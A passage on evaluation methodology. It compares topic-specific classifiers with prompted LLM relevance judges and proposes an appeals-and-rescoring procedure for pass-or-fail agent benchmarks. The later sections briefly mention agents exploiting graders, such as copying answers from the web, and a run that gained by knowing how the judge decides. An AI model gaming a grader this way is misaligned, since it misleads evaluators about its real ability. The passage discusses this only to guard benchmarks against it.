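A middle option between human judging and a general-purpose model judge is to train a classifier to imitate one assessor on one topic. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, start with monoT5, a neural model that ranks passages, and train a small set of additional weights separately for each topic. They want each classifier to fit its assessor's decisions so closely that it is useless for any other topic, and so can't serve as a general search system. A developer could still use it to reorder results for the topic it was trained on, but that would be cheating.

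On a TREC collection from 2020, the classifiers' agreement with the assessors was 0.81 to 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Five language models with ordinary prompts reached only 0.32 to 0.58. The gap was smaller for system rankings. For nDCG@10, the average correlation with the human ranking was 0.84 to 0.89 for the classifiers and 0.64 to 0.85 for the prompted models, compared with 0.33 when unjudged documents counted as irrelevant. The prompted models accepted too many documents, but did so for all systems alike.

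The classifiers learned from 64 to 256 judgments per topic, while the prompted models had at most eight examples, so part of the classifiers' advantage comes from having more information. Gienapp and colleagues simulated new systems by leaving out randomly chosen runs, which probably resembled the remaining ones, so a system that searches in a new way would be a harder test. On Robust04, whose news articles differ from monoT5's original training data, roughly a quarter or more of the documents the classifiers accepted were irrelevant.

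In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026), people judge each system's top three documents. One model turns those judgments into a written description of what counts as relevant for the topic, and another uses it to judge the documents at ranks four to ten. Prompts with these descriptions worked much better than prompts with no examples and generally better than prompts with a few examples.

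Their baseline results also show that filling holes can make an evaluation worse. They measured how well each set of judgments reproduced the official conclusions about which systems differ significantly, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On TREC-8, the human judgments alone scored 0.83. Adding labels from a small model given no examples lowered the score to 0.51, and even the best prompt with examples reached only 0.73. On a newer collection of short passages, labels from prompts with examples raised the score from 0.73 to as much as 0.93. A builder should therefore test a judge on documents that people have already judged before using it to fill holes.

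It also matters whether the same judge labels every system's documents. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* found that GPT-3.5 ranked systems much as people did when it judged the whole pool. But when it judged only the documents from a new system that people hadn't labeled, that system ended up further from its correct rank than when a model trained on the human judgments labeled them. If a judge is too lenient and labels only the new system's documents, it raises that system's score without raising the others.

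### An appeals procedure for agent benchmarks

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the counterpart of judging a newcomer's documents is reviewing its rejected solutions. Developers usually have the best reason to look for wrong rejections, so the maintainers can let them appeal. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. **Appeal.** The developer submits the rejected output, the full record of the attempt and the grader's log, and identifies the requirement in the task text that the output meets.
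2. **Review.** At least two people judge the output from the task text, without knowing which system produced it. The maintainers mix in failures that nobody appealed and some recorded passes.
3. **Revision.** If the output is correct, the maintainers change the grader so that it accepts any solution that is correct for the same reason.
4. **Rescoring.** They run the new grader on the stored outputs of every system, including outputs that passed before.
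5. **Release.** They publish a numbered version with a list of changed tasks, the reasons, and every system's old and new scores.

In the third step, adding the appealed output to a list of accepted answers is rarely enough, because the next system's code will differ from it, so the test usually has to change too. In the pyreverse task, for instance, the new test would check the diagram instead of the function name. Before release, the new grader should be checked against the reference solution, other correct solutions, deliberately broken versions of them, and known exploits.

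Rescoring usually takes far less computing than running the agents again, but it is possible only if the maintainers have kept enough records of the original runs. For a coding task, the submitted patch and a copy of the software environment are enough. For an airline booking task, the final database and the agent's messages are enough. For a task on the live web, the maintainers need screenshots and saved pages, because the page that an agent used may have changed.

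A benchmark of 500 tasks illustrates the effect of the fourth step. System A's developer appeals 12 failures, and the reviewers uphold eight of the appeals. The revised graders for those eight tasks also pass six stored outputs from system B and seven from system C:

| System | Passes before the appeal | If only the appealed verdicts change | After rescoring every system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | 358 | 358 |
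| B | 345 | 345 | 351 |
| C | 340 | 340 | 347 |

Changing only A's verdicts would widen its lead over B from five tasks to 13. When B is rescored too, the lead is seven. Even seven may be too large, because A's developer had no reason to report graders that wrongly reject only B's solutions.

Model judges can help with the second step. Two models could check every stored failure, and people could review any that at least one model marks correct, plus a random sample of the rest. A model judge should run the code where possible and should not come from the same family as a system under review. It may be too strict if it is given a worked solution.

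### What the procedure costs

**Scores from different versions of the references are not directly comparable.** Gienapp and colleagues warn of this for expanded relevance judgments and advise rescoring both systems in any comparison. After CORE-Bench's regrading, only one system had a manually checked score, so that score was not directly comparable with the others.

Pass-or-fail benchmarks have an advantage here because a revised grader affects only its own task, whereas an added document can change the average precision of every system on its topic. If a new version changes eight of 500 graders, no score can move by more than 1.6 points. A system whose outputs are lost can keep its old score, reported with a margin of 1.6 points. Releasing corrections in batches, perhaps twice a year, also gives researchers time to compare systems on the same version.

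Changing the task text is more disruptive. If a new sentence in the airline's policy forbids changes after an upgrade, the stored attempts can't fairly be graded under it, because the systems were responding to the old policy. The maintainers must then run the systems again or leave the task out of comparisons with the old version.

**Developers who appeal get extra scrutiny of their failures.** Suppose reviewers mistake 5% of real failures for correct work. A developer who appeals 150 real failures would then gain seven or eight tasks, or about 1.5 points on a 500-task benchmark. A large company can afford many appeals, while a small research group may make none. Developers are unlikely to appeal wrong acceptances, so appeals alone push scores upwards.

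The maintainers can limit this by giving everyone the same quota of appeals and reviewing an equal random sample of failures and passes from every system. Estimates of the benchmark's error rates should come from the random sample, not from the appeals. Rescoring also lets other systems benefit from a justified appeal, although those most like the appellant's will probably gain the most.

**An appeal can lead reviewers to accept an exploit as a correct solution.** The final output may look correct even if the agent copied the answer from the web, so reviewers need to see the whole attempt. If they disagree about what the rules mean, as people did over the upgraded airline ticket, the maintainers should clarify the task in the next version instead of accepting the output in the current one.

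Accepting an exploit as a correct solution does more damage than a single wrong verdict, because every later system can use it and developers may train their models on tasks with the same loophole. The Waterloo run shows how much a system can gain when its designers know how the judge decides. The maintainers can publish the reason for a change while keeping the accepted solution and the new tests private, which also keeps them out of training data. If someone later shows that an accepted solution was an exploit, the maintainers can withdraw the change in a new version and rescore the stored outputs again.
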